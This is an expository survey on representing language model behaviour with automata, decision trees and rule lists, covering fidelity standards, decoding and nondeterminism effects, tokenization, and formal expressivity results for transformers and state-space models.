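# Automata, decision trees and rule systems as models of language model behaviour

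## What it means for an automaton or rule set to represent a language model

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Large ones are neural networks with billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can predict what the network will do by reading them. Finite automata, decision trees and rule lists are far simpler. People can draw and read them on paper, and for many questions a computer can check every case. Researchers in testing, verification and security have therefore tried to build them to stand in for a language model or for part of what it does, and usually call the stand-in an abstraction. How good an abstraction is depends on what "stand in for" means, and people use the phrase for quite different things.

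### The model as a function

A language model is a function that takes any finite string of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and returns a probability distribution over the next token, with a special stop symbol among the options. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) uses this definition. The definition doesn't require a neural network, so a big enough lookup table also counts.

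To generate text, the program computes the next-token distribution for the prompt, draws a token from it, appends that token and repeats the process on the longer string until it draws the stop symbol. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, including the stop symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a one-letter vocabulary. Expressed as next-token probabilities, the model gives 1/2 to another "a" and 1/2 to stopping, whatever came before. A string of n a's therefore has probability (1/2)^(n+1), and these probabilities sum to 1 over all n ≥ 0.

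Other papers, including *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), define a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings. This differs slightly from the next-token definition, as an example from Cotterell and colleagues shows. A coin lands heads or tails with equal chance on the first toss. After heads, it can only land heads. After tails, it either lands tails again or the game ends. Every next-step distribution is well defined, but half the probability goes to an endless sequence of heads, so the probabilities of the finite strings add up to only 1/2. The coin is therefore a language model under the next-token definition but not under the complete-string one. The next-token definition is more convenient for building abstractions because the network computes that distribution at each step.

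### Automata, trees and rule lists

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite number of states, including one start state and some accepting states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. For example, a DFA can have two states, Even and Odd, with Even as both the start state and the only accepting state. If reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, this DFA accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A set of strings is called a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

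A language model returns a distribution over tokens rather than accepting or rejecting a string, as a DFA does. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) therefore treats the transformer, the network design behind current language models, as a function from a string to a single token. For each token, the strings to which the model responds with that token form a set, and one can ask whether a DFA recognises that set.

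The alternative is to give the machine richer outputs. A Moore machine is a finite automaton that attaches an output to every state. The output can be a word such as "even" or "odd", or it can be a probability distribution, which makes the machine itself a small language model. For example, a two-state machine might output "a" with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1 in its first state, and always output "b" in its second. Reading "a" leads to the second state, and reading "b" leads back to the first. Starting in the first state, this machine can generate the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on.

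Unlike an automaton, a decision tree has no running state. It tests the input, follows the branch for the result, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A tree for guessing the next word might first test whether the last word is "New". If not, it outputs "the". If so, it tests whether the word "sheep" occurs earlier, and outputs "Zealand" if it does and "York" if it doesn't. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements with a default at the end, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the output. An example is "If the last word is 'Dear', output 'Sir'; if the text has an open bracket, output a closing one; otherwise output 'the'." Swapping the first two rules changes the output for any text that meets both conditions.

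Which form is compact depends heavily on the behaviour. Suppose a decision tree can only test single positions, such as whether the fifth symbol is a 1. To decide whether a string of 20 symbols has an even number of 1s, it must test all 20 positions on every path, which takes more than a million leaves, while a DFA needs only two states. But a tree that can count positions from the end needs just one test to decide whether the tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA needs 1,024 states for this, because it reads the string without knowing its length in advance and so has to keep track of the last ten symbols. The size of a tree or rule set also depends heavily on which tests are available. If a tree could test directly whether the number of 1s is even, it would need only that test to decide the first example.

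### When do two prefixes share a state?

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that gives the minimum number of states a DFA needs to recognise a language. For a language L, meaning any set of strings, a continuation z is a distinguishing suffix for two prefixes u and v if exactly one of uz and vz is in L. Two prefixes with no distinguishing suffix are equivalent, and this equivalence sorts all possible prefixes into classes. As *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the theorem, L is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest DFA for L has exactly one state per class.

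Once two prefixes lead a DFA to the same state, it treats every continuation of them alike. Prefixes from different classes therefore can't share a state, so the DFA needs at least one state per class. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states. Reading a symbol moves the DFA from the class of u to the class of u followed by that symbol, and the result is the same for every member of the starting class.

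The language of strings with "an even number of 1s" has two classes of prefixes, even and odd. If two prefixes have the same parity, any continuation adds the same number of 1s to both, so the resulting strings are either both in the language or both outside it. If the prefixes have different parity, the empty continuation is enough to distinguish them, because one is already in the language and the other is not. The smallest automaton for this language therefore has two states.

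No DFA recognises the language of strings with as many a's as b's. Among the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on, a run of i b's completes only the prefix with i a's to a string in the language. For example, bb completes aa but no other prefix in the series. Every two prefixes in this infinite series are therefore distinguishable, so there are infinitely many classes, which would require infinitely many states. A machine with a million states could handle many inputs correctly, but it would reach the same state for two different numbers of a's and so misclassify some string.

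No real model reads unbounded text, and a model with a bounded context has only finitely many distinct inputs, so a finite machine for it exists in principle. One might raise this as an objection to arguments that assume unbounded text, as people did about brains long before there were language models.

### Nerve nets and regular events

Automata theory began partly as a theory of neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described nets of idealised neurons that either fire or don't at each time step. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. For nets without loops, McCulloch and Pitts showed that a formula of propositional logic about the recent inputs describes when each neuron fires. Nets with loops are harder to describe, because activity can circulate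 in them indefinitely and so retain information about inputs from long ago.

The logician Stephen Kleene found the part of their paper on arbitrary nets obscure and worked the problem out afresh. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Kleene (1951) asked which properties of an input history a net can register in its state, and found that they are the "regular events". These are built from input patterns of fixed length by three operations: taking either of two events, placing one event straight after another, and repeating an event any number of times. "An odd number of firings" is one example. Kleene proved that for every regular event there is a net that registers it, and that no finite automaton of any kind can register anything else. He also partly anticipated the later theorem when he remarked that an automaton's state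 can determine only which of finitely many mutually exclusive classes the past belongs to.

An event outside the class is an input that fires at exactly the moments 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. During a long silence, a machine with r states must revisit a state within r steps, and from then on it cycles. The gaps between square numbers keep growing, so eventually one is long enough that, when the next firing is due, the machine is in a state it has already passed through during the silence.

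To answer the objection about finite lives, Kleene estimated a 100-year human lifetime at about 3 × 10^12 moments and considered a nervous system that handled each time lag separately. Someone who burned a hand on the stove on Monday would need one circuit for not touching it on Tuesday and a partly different one for Wednesday. Kleene argued that it made more sense to treat organisms and machines as if they were immortal, because the real problem is to explain how a relatively small mechanism produces complex behaviour over a long life. This seems right for language models too, since a table with an entry for every possible input is finite but doesn't help anyone inspect the model.

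### Three standards of representation

Exact agreement, the strictest standard, requires the abstraction and the model to give the same output on every input. A claim of exact agreement must specify whether that output is a verdict, the most probable token or the whole distribution. For whole distributions, Cotterell and colleagues call a language model finite-state if some weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers, assigns every string the same probability as the model. One counterexample refutes exact agreement, but testing cannot prove it over infinitely many inputs, so a proof must use facts about how the model is built.

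Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, extend the equivalence behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem from sets of strings to language models and use it to define regular language models. In the simplest version, two prefixes are equivalent if appending the same continuation to both always gives the same next-token distribution. *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences* (2026) treats a related case in which the prefix also determines which symbols may follow. Two prefixes are then compared only on continuations that both allow.

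Real networks rarely give exactly equal probabilities for two different texts, but merging prefixes whose distributions are only close is a problem because closeness doesn't reliably sort prefixes into classes. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and three prefixes give the word "yes" probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58. The second prefix is close to both the first and the third, but the first and third aren't close to each other. Carrasco and colleagues show that the correspondence between regular models and recognisable ones fails for relations that lack the necessary structure.

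The second standard, agreement at a stated rate, allows some errors. Researchers choose a distribution over inputs, draw a sample and report how often the abstraction and the model give the same answer. This rate is the abstraction's fidelity. Because it is an average over a distribution, like the quantities Re and colleagues estimate by sampling, ordinary statistics apply. If the true rate is 99% and the sample has 10,000 independent inputs, the standard error is about a tenth of a percentage point.

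A fidelity score can't be interpreted without knowing the input distribution. For example, a model might accept only one string of 30 binary symbols, a password. An automaton that rejects everything would agree with it on all but one of roughly a billion strings. Its fidelity would be almost perfect on uniformly drawn inputs, but could be near zero on inputs from people who know the password. Measuring such rare cases takes many samples even with good methods. In one experiment on rare events, Re and colleagues cut the variance of an existing estimator by a median of 12%, a modest gain equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations.

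The level of agreement also depends on whether it is measured per token or over whole sequences. If an abstraction picked the same next token as the model 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, the two would generate the same 100 tokens only about 37% of the time.

The third standard, preservation of a property, requires only that the abstraction give the right answer to one question, not that it agree with the model in general. For example, the question might be whether a model that handles payments can ever send one before a person has approved it. A two-state machine, with the states "approved" and "not approved", may be enough, provided that it allows every sequence of actions the model can produce. It may also allow others. If none of the allowed sequences contains an unapproved payment, the model can't make one. If one of them does, the alarm may be false, because the model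 may never produce that sequence.

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, offer a definition that fits this standard well. The analyst picks a computation, a range of contexts, and a way of observing the computation's outcome that keeps only the relevant distinctions. Two inputs have the same type if their observed outcomes agree in every context in that range. This is the Myhill–Nerode equivalence with the analyst's own observation in place of "accept or reject". The types depend on the model's current parameters, so further training can change them, and an abstraction built on the old types may no longer hold.

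An automaton that agrees exactly with the model also meets the other two standards, as long as the property depends only on the outputs compared. Neither of the two weaker standards implies the other. The automaton that rejects everything has nearly perfect fidelity on uniform inputs but gives the wrong answer when asked whether any string is accepted. The two-state payment machine doesn't predict which words the model will write, so it would do badly on any test of next-token agreement, but the question about approvals doesn't depend on those words.

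## Fixing the behaviour to be modelled

A language model's output depends on its weights, the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the network's scores, and the software that runs the network. Two people who each build an automaton of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, may therefore have modelled different functions. Anyone building an abstraction has to fix these things first and also choose its alphabet, the set of symbols it reads and writes.

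### Prompt and decoding settings

The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, describe the steps around that computation as a series of transformations, each of which turns one language model into another. Prompting is the simplest of these. If L is the model and v the prompt, the prompted model responds to a string u as L would respond to vu, so changing even one word of the prompt gives a different function.

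To turn scores into probabilities, the program divides each score by the temperature, takes the exponential and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, the program instead picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

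Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. Top-k with k = 2, applied at temperature 1, keeps only the first two tokens and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. The order of the steps also matters, because top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three tokens if the program applies it before lowering the temperature to 0.5, but only two if it applies it afterwards.

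A temperature above 0 changes how probable each string is but not which strings are possible. Top-k and top-p do change which strings are possible, because they remove tokens. Without them, every token keeps some probability, so a one-state DFA that accepts everything describes the set of possible outputs perfectly but is uninformative. Iturbide and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a number between −1 and 1 at its default settings (temperature 0.7, k = 20, p = 0.8) and found that the probability of a negative answer was zero. Without top-k and top-p, the same weights would give every negative number some probability.

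They also restricted GPT-2 to digits and the decimal point, required the format "0." followed by digits, and asked for an example of a number between 0 and 1. With k = 200 and greedy decoding, the only possible output was 0.5. At temperature 1, the model finished a number about 57% of the time and otherwise reached a dead end. After "0.7", for instance, neither a digit nor the stop symbol was among the top 200 tokens, so no allowed token remained. A program can then report an error or go back and try something else. Iturbide and colleagues proved that blocking the steps that lead straight into dead ends leaves the set of complete outputs unchanged but alters their probabilities. An automaton that only accepts or rejects outputs would therefore remain correct, but a weighted automaton would need rebuilding because it also models the probabilities.

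Greedy decoding from a fixed prompt gives a single string, so there is little to model unless the prompt varies. Sampling gives a distribution over strings even for one prompt, so the abstraction must either include probabilities or describe only which outputs are possible. A length limit matters in both cases, because stopping after n tokens can produce fragments that the model would never have ended there.

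Users of some hosted models no longer have these choices. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, its Opus models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards reject any request that sets temperature, top-k or top-p to a non-default value. Moonshot AI likewise fixes temperature and top-p for its model kimi-k2.6. Greedy decoding is then unavailable, and the behaviour to model is sampling at the vendor's settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* adds two restrictions for those models. Users can't switch off the reasoning that the model may do before it answers, and they can't write the beginning of the answer for it. The second restriction is an obstacle to building automata, since many methods need to know what the model would do after a given partial answer. Pasting the partial answer into the prompt is not equivalent, because the model then reads it as part of the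 prompt rather than as the start of its own answer.

### Identical requests, different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different texts. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and getting 80 different completions. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". An abstraction that gives one fixed answer could therefore have matched at most 7.8% of these runs in full.

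Rounding can make a language model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score. A shared server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs on its graphics processors (GPUs) split up these sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding errors in one user's answer therefore depend on how busy the server is. They are usually too small to matter, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

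Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits each time. It concluded that the variation doesn't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation, because a seed controls the random draws in sampling and not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

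To fix this, the company rewrote the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions then came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this "batch-invariant" version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta option that users of that serving software have to switch on. It can also slow down requests that don't need it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together and saw throughput fall from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them needed a repeatable answer. Their alternative generates text the fast way, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to the last matching token whenever the two versions differ.

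Besides batch size, the number and version of the GPUs also change greedy outputs, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined prefix caching, in which a server reuses stored results when a request begins with text it has already processed. It used 80 multi-step tasks with software tools and sent requests one at a time so that batching couldn't interfere. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B's output differed from the freshly computed output in 37.4% of the tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. Resetting the cache to an earlier state brought back the earlier output, so the server was deterministic, but its output depended on its history as well as on the request.

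This complicates learning an automaton by querying a model, because the learning program sends thousands of strings with shared beginnings, and the answer to one query may depend on earlier queries. It seems wise to turn the cache off while building the abstraction. If the deployed system runs with the cache on, its outputs may still differ from those used to build the abstraction.

Testing for determinism takes many repeated requests. If a prompt produces the rarer completion 0.8% of the time, as at the Feynman split, ten repeats will miss it 92% of the time, 100 will miss it 45% of the time, and 500 will miss it less than 2% of the time. The repeats should run in random order and under realistic load. If the answers vary, one option is to model the next-token distribution to within a tolerance, since the probabilities usually move only slightly even when the top token changes. Another is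 to use coarser symbols, so that "Queens, New York" and "New York City" count as the same answer.

### Characters, tokens or classes of messages

An abstraction can read tokens, characters, or symbols that each stand for a class of messages. Tokens match the network's steps, but they make a large alphabet (about 50,000 symbols for GPT-2), and other models divide text differently. The tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces up to about 35% more tokens for the same text than its predecessor, so a token-level automaton for an older Claude model would not read the same input.

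Characters are fewer and more familiar than tokens, but one text can correspond to many token sequences. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Hello, world". GPT-2 normally splits it into "Hello", a comma and " world" (tokens 15496, 11 and 995), but splitting "Hello" into "Hell" and "o" produces the same text (tokens 28254, 78, 11 and 995). Given that a text begins "Hello, worl", GPT-2 assigns the first sequence a probability of 98.2% and the second about 0.002%. A text of 12 characters has 2,048 possible splits, although most contain pieces that aren't in the vocabulary.

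An automaton that reads characters needs a translation step before it can follow a model that writes tokens. If the automaton only accepts or rejects strings, the translation is easy, because it adds a transition for each token but no new states. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string has an even number of 1s. If the model writes "11" as a single token, the automaton reads both characters and returns to the state it started in. The token "10" moves it to the other state.

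The probability of a text is harder to compute, because it is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that spells the text. Most people count only the standard sequence. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated that leaving out the other sequences changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by more for text with long, complex words.

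The bigger danger is stopping a prompt in the middle of a token. When Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 "In the kingdom of the blind, the", it assigned probability 0.98 to " one" and completed the proverb. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10^-7, and the greedy continuation began "ills of the world". GPT-2 normally writes the space and the word as a single token, so a separate space before a word is rare in its training data. A program that builds a character automaton by querying the network after every character would have this problem at every space, and would record the effects as part of the model's behaviour. Vieira and colleagues avoid the problem by considering all token sequences whose text begins with the prompt, including those whose last token runs past its end. The number of such sequences can grow exponentially, but a search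 for the most probable ones gave a good approximation on four models.

For conversations, even words may be too fine a unit. A model of a booking assistant could use the input symbols "request", "confirm" and "cancel", and a model of a software agent could use the names of the tools it calls. Someone then has to define which messages each symbol covers, and a symbol may group messages that the assistant treats differently. If "yes" and "yes, but not on Friday" both count as "confirm", the assistant may respond differently to each, and no deterministic machine over those symbols can predict both responses.

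### Narrowing the task

The GPT-2 number task shows how much a narrow specification helps. There are 177,156 strings of up to five symbols over ten digits and a point, compared with more than 10^23 over GPT-2's full vocabulary. With k = 200, the model can finish only the numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and five states are enough to describe this. Iturbide and colleagues also learned a seven-state Moore machine for k = 310, where 0.6 and 0.12 become possible too.

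The drawback is that the machine describes very little. It covers one prompt and might not hold if someone rephrased the question. It was checked only on short strings. It also leaves out numbers that GPT-2 would write with multi-digit tokens such as "12", which may be how it often writes decimals. What the machine accepts depends on an arbitrary cutoff. The tokens ranked 310th and 311th probably have almost the same score, so a rounding difference could determine which of them is allowed.

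A specification for this example could look as follows. The last two rows are suggestions for anyone repeating the work.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-2 |
| Prompt | "An example of real number in the interval [0, 1) is: " |
| Alphabet | Ten digits and the decimal point, one token each |
| Format | "0." followed by digits |
| Decoding | k = 310, temperature 1, no top-p |
| Output compared | Whether the model can stop here: yes, no or dead end |
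| Strings checked | Up to five symbols |
| Serving | One request at a time, prefix caching off, hardware and software versions recorded |
| Repeat test | 500 repeats of each of 20 queries, in random order, with no change of verdict |

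## Which automata and logics match a single pass of a transformer

Specifying which function to model doesn't establish whether any automaton computes it exactly, and testing can't establish this either. Researchers have therefore analysed the transformer's design and proved exactly which languages several simplified versions can recognise. Most of these proofs concern a single pass, in which the network reads a string once and gives one output. Letting the network write intermediate steps and read them back adds a lot of computational power.

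A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and updates all the vectors layer by layer. For each position, an attention layer scores the relevance of other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. Real models use soft attention, which exponentiates and rescales the scores so that every position gets some weight. Theorists often study hard attention instead, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position and settles ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost one. A mask hides some positions from others. In a language model, it hides all later positions from each position, and a strict mask also hides the position from itself. Lin and Barcelo point out that a transformer with no mask and no information about positions classifies every reordering of a string the same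 way.

### Hard attention and the star-free languages

(ab)* is the set of strings made of zero or more copies of ab, and (ab)+ is the same set without the empty string. A regular language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without repetition. Despite its star, (ab)* is star-free, because it contains exactly the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and don't contain aa or bb. The set of even-length strings of a's, (aa)*, is not star-free.

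*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the result in its title for transformers with strict masking and no position information. The proof uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which defines the same class of languages. An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a string, and the string belongs to the language if the formula is true at the last position. The simplest formula, a, is true wherever the symbol is an a. Formulas can be combined with "not", "and", "or" and "since". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true at every position in between.

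Two special cases have their own notation. "False since ψ" can be true only if no positions lie between the current one and the one where ψ was true, so it means ψ was true at the previous position (Yψ, for "yesterday"). "True since ψ" means ψ was true at some earlier position (Pψ, for "past").

A formula for (ab)+ over the symbols a and b can look for bad positions, where an a comes straight after an a, or a b doesn't come straight after an a:

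bad = (a and Ya) or (b and not Ya)

(ab)+ = b and not bad and not P(bad)

In abab, the first a has no predecessor, so Ya is false there and the position is not bad. Every b follows an a, no a follows an a, and the last symbol is a b, so the formula is true at the end. In abbab, the third position is bad because it holds a b that follows another b, so P(bad) is true at every later position and the formula rejects the string.

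To turn a formula into a transformer, Yang and colleagues give each part of the formula one coordinate of the vectors, set to 1 where that part is true and 0 where it is false. For "φ since ψ", each position attends to the nearest earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and copies the value of ψ from there. The copied value is 1 if φ has held since ψ was last true, and 0 if φ was false more recently than ψ was true. A transformer can also be turned into a formula, because hard attention copies one vector and never mixes several. Only finitely many different vectors can therefore occur, however long the string is, and formulas can describe which one is at each position. Each level of nested operators takes one layer, and adding a layer always lets transformers recognize more languages.

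No LTL formula defines (aa)*, because on strings containing only a's, the truth value of every formula eventually stops changing from one position to the next. The formula a is always true, and combining settled formulas with "not", "and" or "or" gives a settled formula. Suppose φ and ψ have both settled by position N. If ψ has settled as true, "φ since ψ" is true from then on, because ψ held one step earlier. If ψ has settled as false, "φ since ψ" depends on whether ψ held at some position before N and φ has held since then, so it settles too. But the parity of the length so far changes at every position, so no formula can express it. A DFA needs only two states for (aa)* if a is the only symbol, so a small number of states doesn't guarantee that a transformer can match an automaton.

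### Soft attention with rounding

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied transformers closer to real ones, with soft attention, strict masking and fixed precision, meaning that every number is stored in a constant number of bits. Without position encodings, these transformers recognise exactly the languages that LTL can define with P as its only temporal operator. Partially ordered DFAs, which never return to a state after leaving it, recognise the same languages.

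The class is smaller partly because of rounding. Suppose the smallest positive number the format can hold is 0.001, and 5,000 earlier positions share the attention equally. Each should get a weight of 0.0002, but this rounds to 0, as if none of those positions existed. Li and Cotterell solve this by adding another layer. They mark each position where ψ is true and the first layer also found an earlier ψ. Only a limited number of positions can meet that condition, so the next layer can search for them without their weights rounding to 0. The transformer can thus tell whether ψ has ever been true, but not which occurrence was the nearest.

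This is enough for "the first symbol is a" and for "an a occurs somewhere before a b". It isn't enough for (ab)* or even for "the last symbol is a", whose smallest DFAs both go back and forth between two states. The second failure arises because a classifier in this theory gives its answer at an end marker and must find the last symbol from there by attention alone, whereas a language model has access to its latest token.

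### Counting

If the attention layers calculate with unlimited precision, small attention weights no longer round to zero. A head (an attention unit within a layer) that spreads its weight evenly over all earlier positions can then compute the exact fraction of them that contain an a, and a later step can compare this with the fraction of b's. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that transformers with unlimited precision in attention and fixed precision everywhere else match a temporal logic that counts positions.

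Lin and Barcelo give a formula in this kind of logic for correctly nested brackets. It requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and zero positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. The string `())(` has two of each but fails at its third symbol. Nesting can go arbitrarily deep, so the language isn't regular and no finite automaton matches the transformer on all strings. The logic can also define `(ab)*`, by requiring that the a's so far always equal the b's or exceed them by one, and that the totals are equal at the end. It can't express parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is even.

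Real hardware has fixed precision, but a network may well still count at ordinary prompt lengths. A counter stored as a 32-bit floating-point number can increase in steps of one up to about 16 million, which is more tokens than most prompts contain, though in the 16-bit format bfloat16 it can only reach 256. The fixed-precision theorems describe what happens as inputs grow arbitrarily long.

### How design details move the boundary

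Standard transformers let each position attend to itself. Yang and colleagues showed that this weakens a hard-attention transformer that has no position information. Such a transformer recognises only star-free languages in which repeating a symbol makes no difference, so it can't accept ab while rejecting aab.

Some models restrict part of their attention to a window of recent tokens, mainly to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that this can also make a transformer more expressive. A head that sees only the previous token supplies the operator Y. Transformers that combine such heads with ordinary ones can recognise (ab)* and "contains ab", but not brackets nested up to two deep. Local heads alone can use only a fixed number of symbols at the end of the string. Windows longer than one token are weaker in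 theory, because a head that averages over the last four tokens can detect an a among them but not its position. However, a network with one-token windows may need more layers to look equally far back.

Most current language models use rotary position encodings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors used to compute attention scores by an angle proportional to each token's position. The score for two tokens then depends on the distance between them. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, found that the effect depends on whether the rotations repeat. If they do, a fixed-precision transformer gains tests such as "this position is even". It can then recognize (aa)*, and also (ab)* by checking for a's at odd positions and b's at even ones. It still can't recognize parity, because the tests depend on position and not on the number of 1s.

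Conventional RoPE never repeats, because one of its rotations is one radian per token and no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Jerad and colleagues showed that it can pick out the token a fixed distance back, but only up to a length at which rounding makes other tokens score almost as high. In their experiments, conventional RoPE made some tasks harder. Networks without position encodings recognised "starts with a" perfectly up to an average length of 470.5. With conventional RoPE, this fell to between 146.9 and 402.9, and the standard setting gave the lowest figure.

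State-space models, such as Mamba, replace attention with a state of fixed size. For each token, they multiply the old state by a gate and add an increment. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) showed in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* that models with diagonal gates, which update each number in the state separately, can recognise every star-free language at fixed precision. If the gates are also non-negative, the models cannot recognise (aa)*, the strings of a's of even length, by an argument much like the one for LTL. When the same symbol repeats, each number can move in only one direction, and at fixed precision it must eventually stop. A gate of −1 could track even and odd lengths by flipping a number's sign at every step.

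If the gate is instead one fixed matrix for all tokens, it can swap two numbers at every step, which also lets the model recognise (aa)*. Alsmann and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that such a model can't compute "since" in general.

The following table compares these designs when used as classifiers. The attention rows assume strict masking, and none has position information except where stated.

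| Network | Logic | (ab)* | (aa)* | Parity | As many a's as b's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | Full LTL | Yes | No | No | No |
| Soft attention, fixed precision | P only | No | No | No | No |
| The same, with some one-token windows | P and Y | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same, with repeating RoPE and no windows | P and position tests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Soft attention, unlimited precision inside attention | Counting | Yes | No | No | Yes |
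| State-space model, diagonal non-negative gates, fixed precision | At least full LTL | Yes | No | No | No |

### Generators can do more than classifiers

A language model predicts the next token after every prefix instead of classifying finished strings, and the 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues shows that this can make the same kind of network more powerful. A fixed-precision soft-attention classifier can't recognise (ab)*, but a language model can generate it without attention, because the allowed next tokens depend only on the symbol just read. The model has to allow "a" or stopping at the beginning and after each b, and only "b" after an a.

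A model generates a string only if it allows each symbol in turn, so the generating process compares every symbol with the one before it. A classifier would have to make that comparison itself. The gain is limited. Generating (aab)* requires distinguishing the first a of each pair from the second, and Yang and colleagues proved that a fixed-precision soft-attention transformer without position encodings can't do this either. With hard attention, generators and classifiers handle the same languages. In the counting case, a classifier with k layers can recognise strings of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, and a generator with k layers can predict the next symbol for k + 2 blocks.

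The difference between classifying strings and generating them is clearer for probabilities. A hard-attention classifier that gives each string a number can assign only finitely many values. A model over a one-letter alphabet that stops with probability 1/2 after every symbol gives each length a different probability, even though its next-token distribution never changes. This is a reason to record next-token distributions when building an abstraction, because asking a model whether whole strings are valid may make it look less capable than it is when it generates them.

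### TC0 and the claims that depend on a conjecture

Circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit of logic gates must be to solve a problem, gives a looser limit on what transformers can do. The class AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. With these gates, circuits can add and multiply numbers in constant depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers that mostly add and multiply, so TC0 plausibly contains the problems it can solve. Lin and Barcelo give this upper bound for a form of hard attention that averages over tied positions. Alsmann and colleagues cite it for state-space models with diagonal or fixed gates, even if the number of bits grows with the logarithm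 of the input length.

The class NC1 contains TC0 and allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains every regular language, but nobody knows whether TC0 does. Suppose each symbol in a string names a way to rearrange five cups, and the question is whether all the cups end up where they started. A DFA with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can answer it. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer within the TC0 bound can solve it in a single pass at every length. If they are equal, the bound doesn't rule this out.

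Most of the limits described so far don't need this conjecture. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity isn't in AC0, so hard attention can't recognise it. The proofs for soft attention at fixed precision and for diagonal state-space models are also unconditional. But the conjecture is needed for the claim that state-space models with arbitrary gates, which can recognise every regular language, are strictly more powerful than those within TC0. Lin and Barcelo also report that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, averaging hard attention with position encodings can recognise every regular language in TC0.

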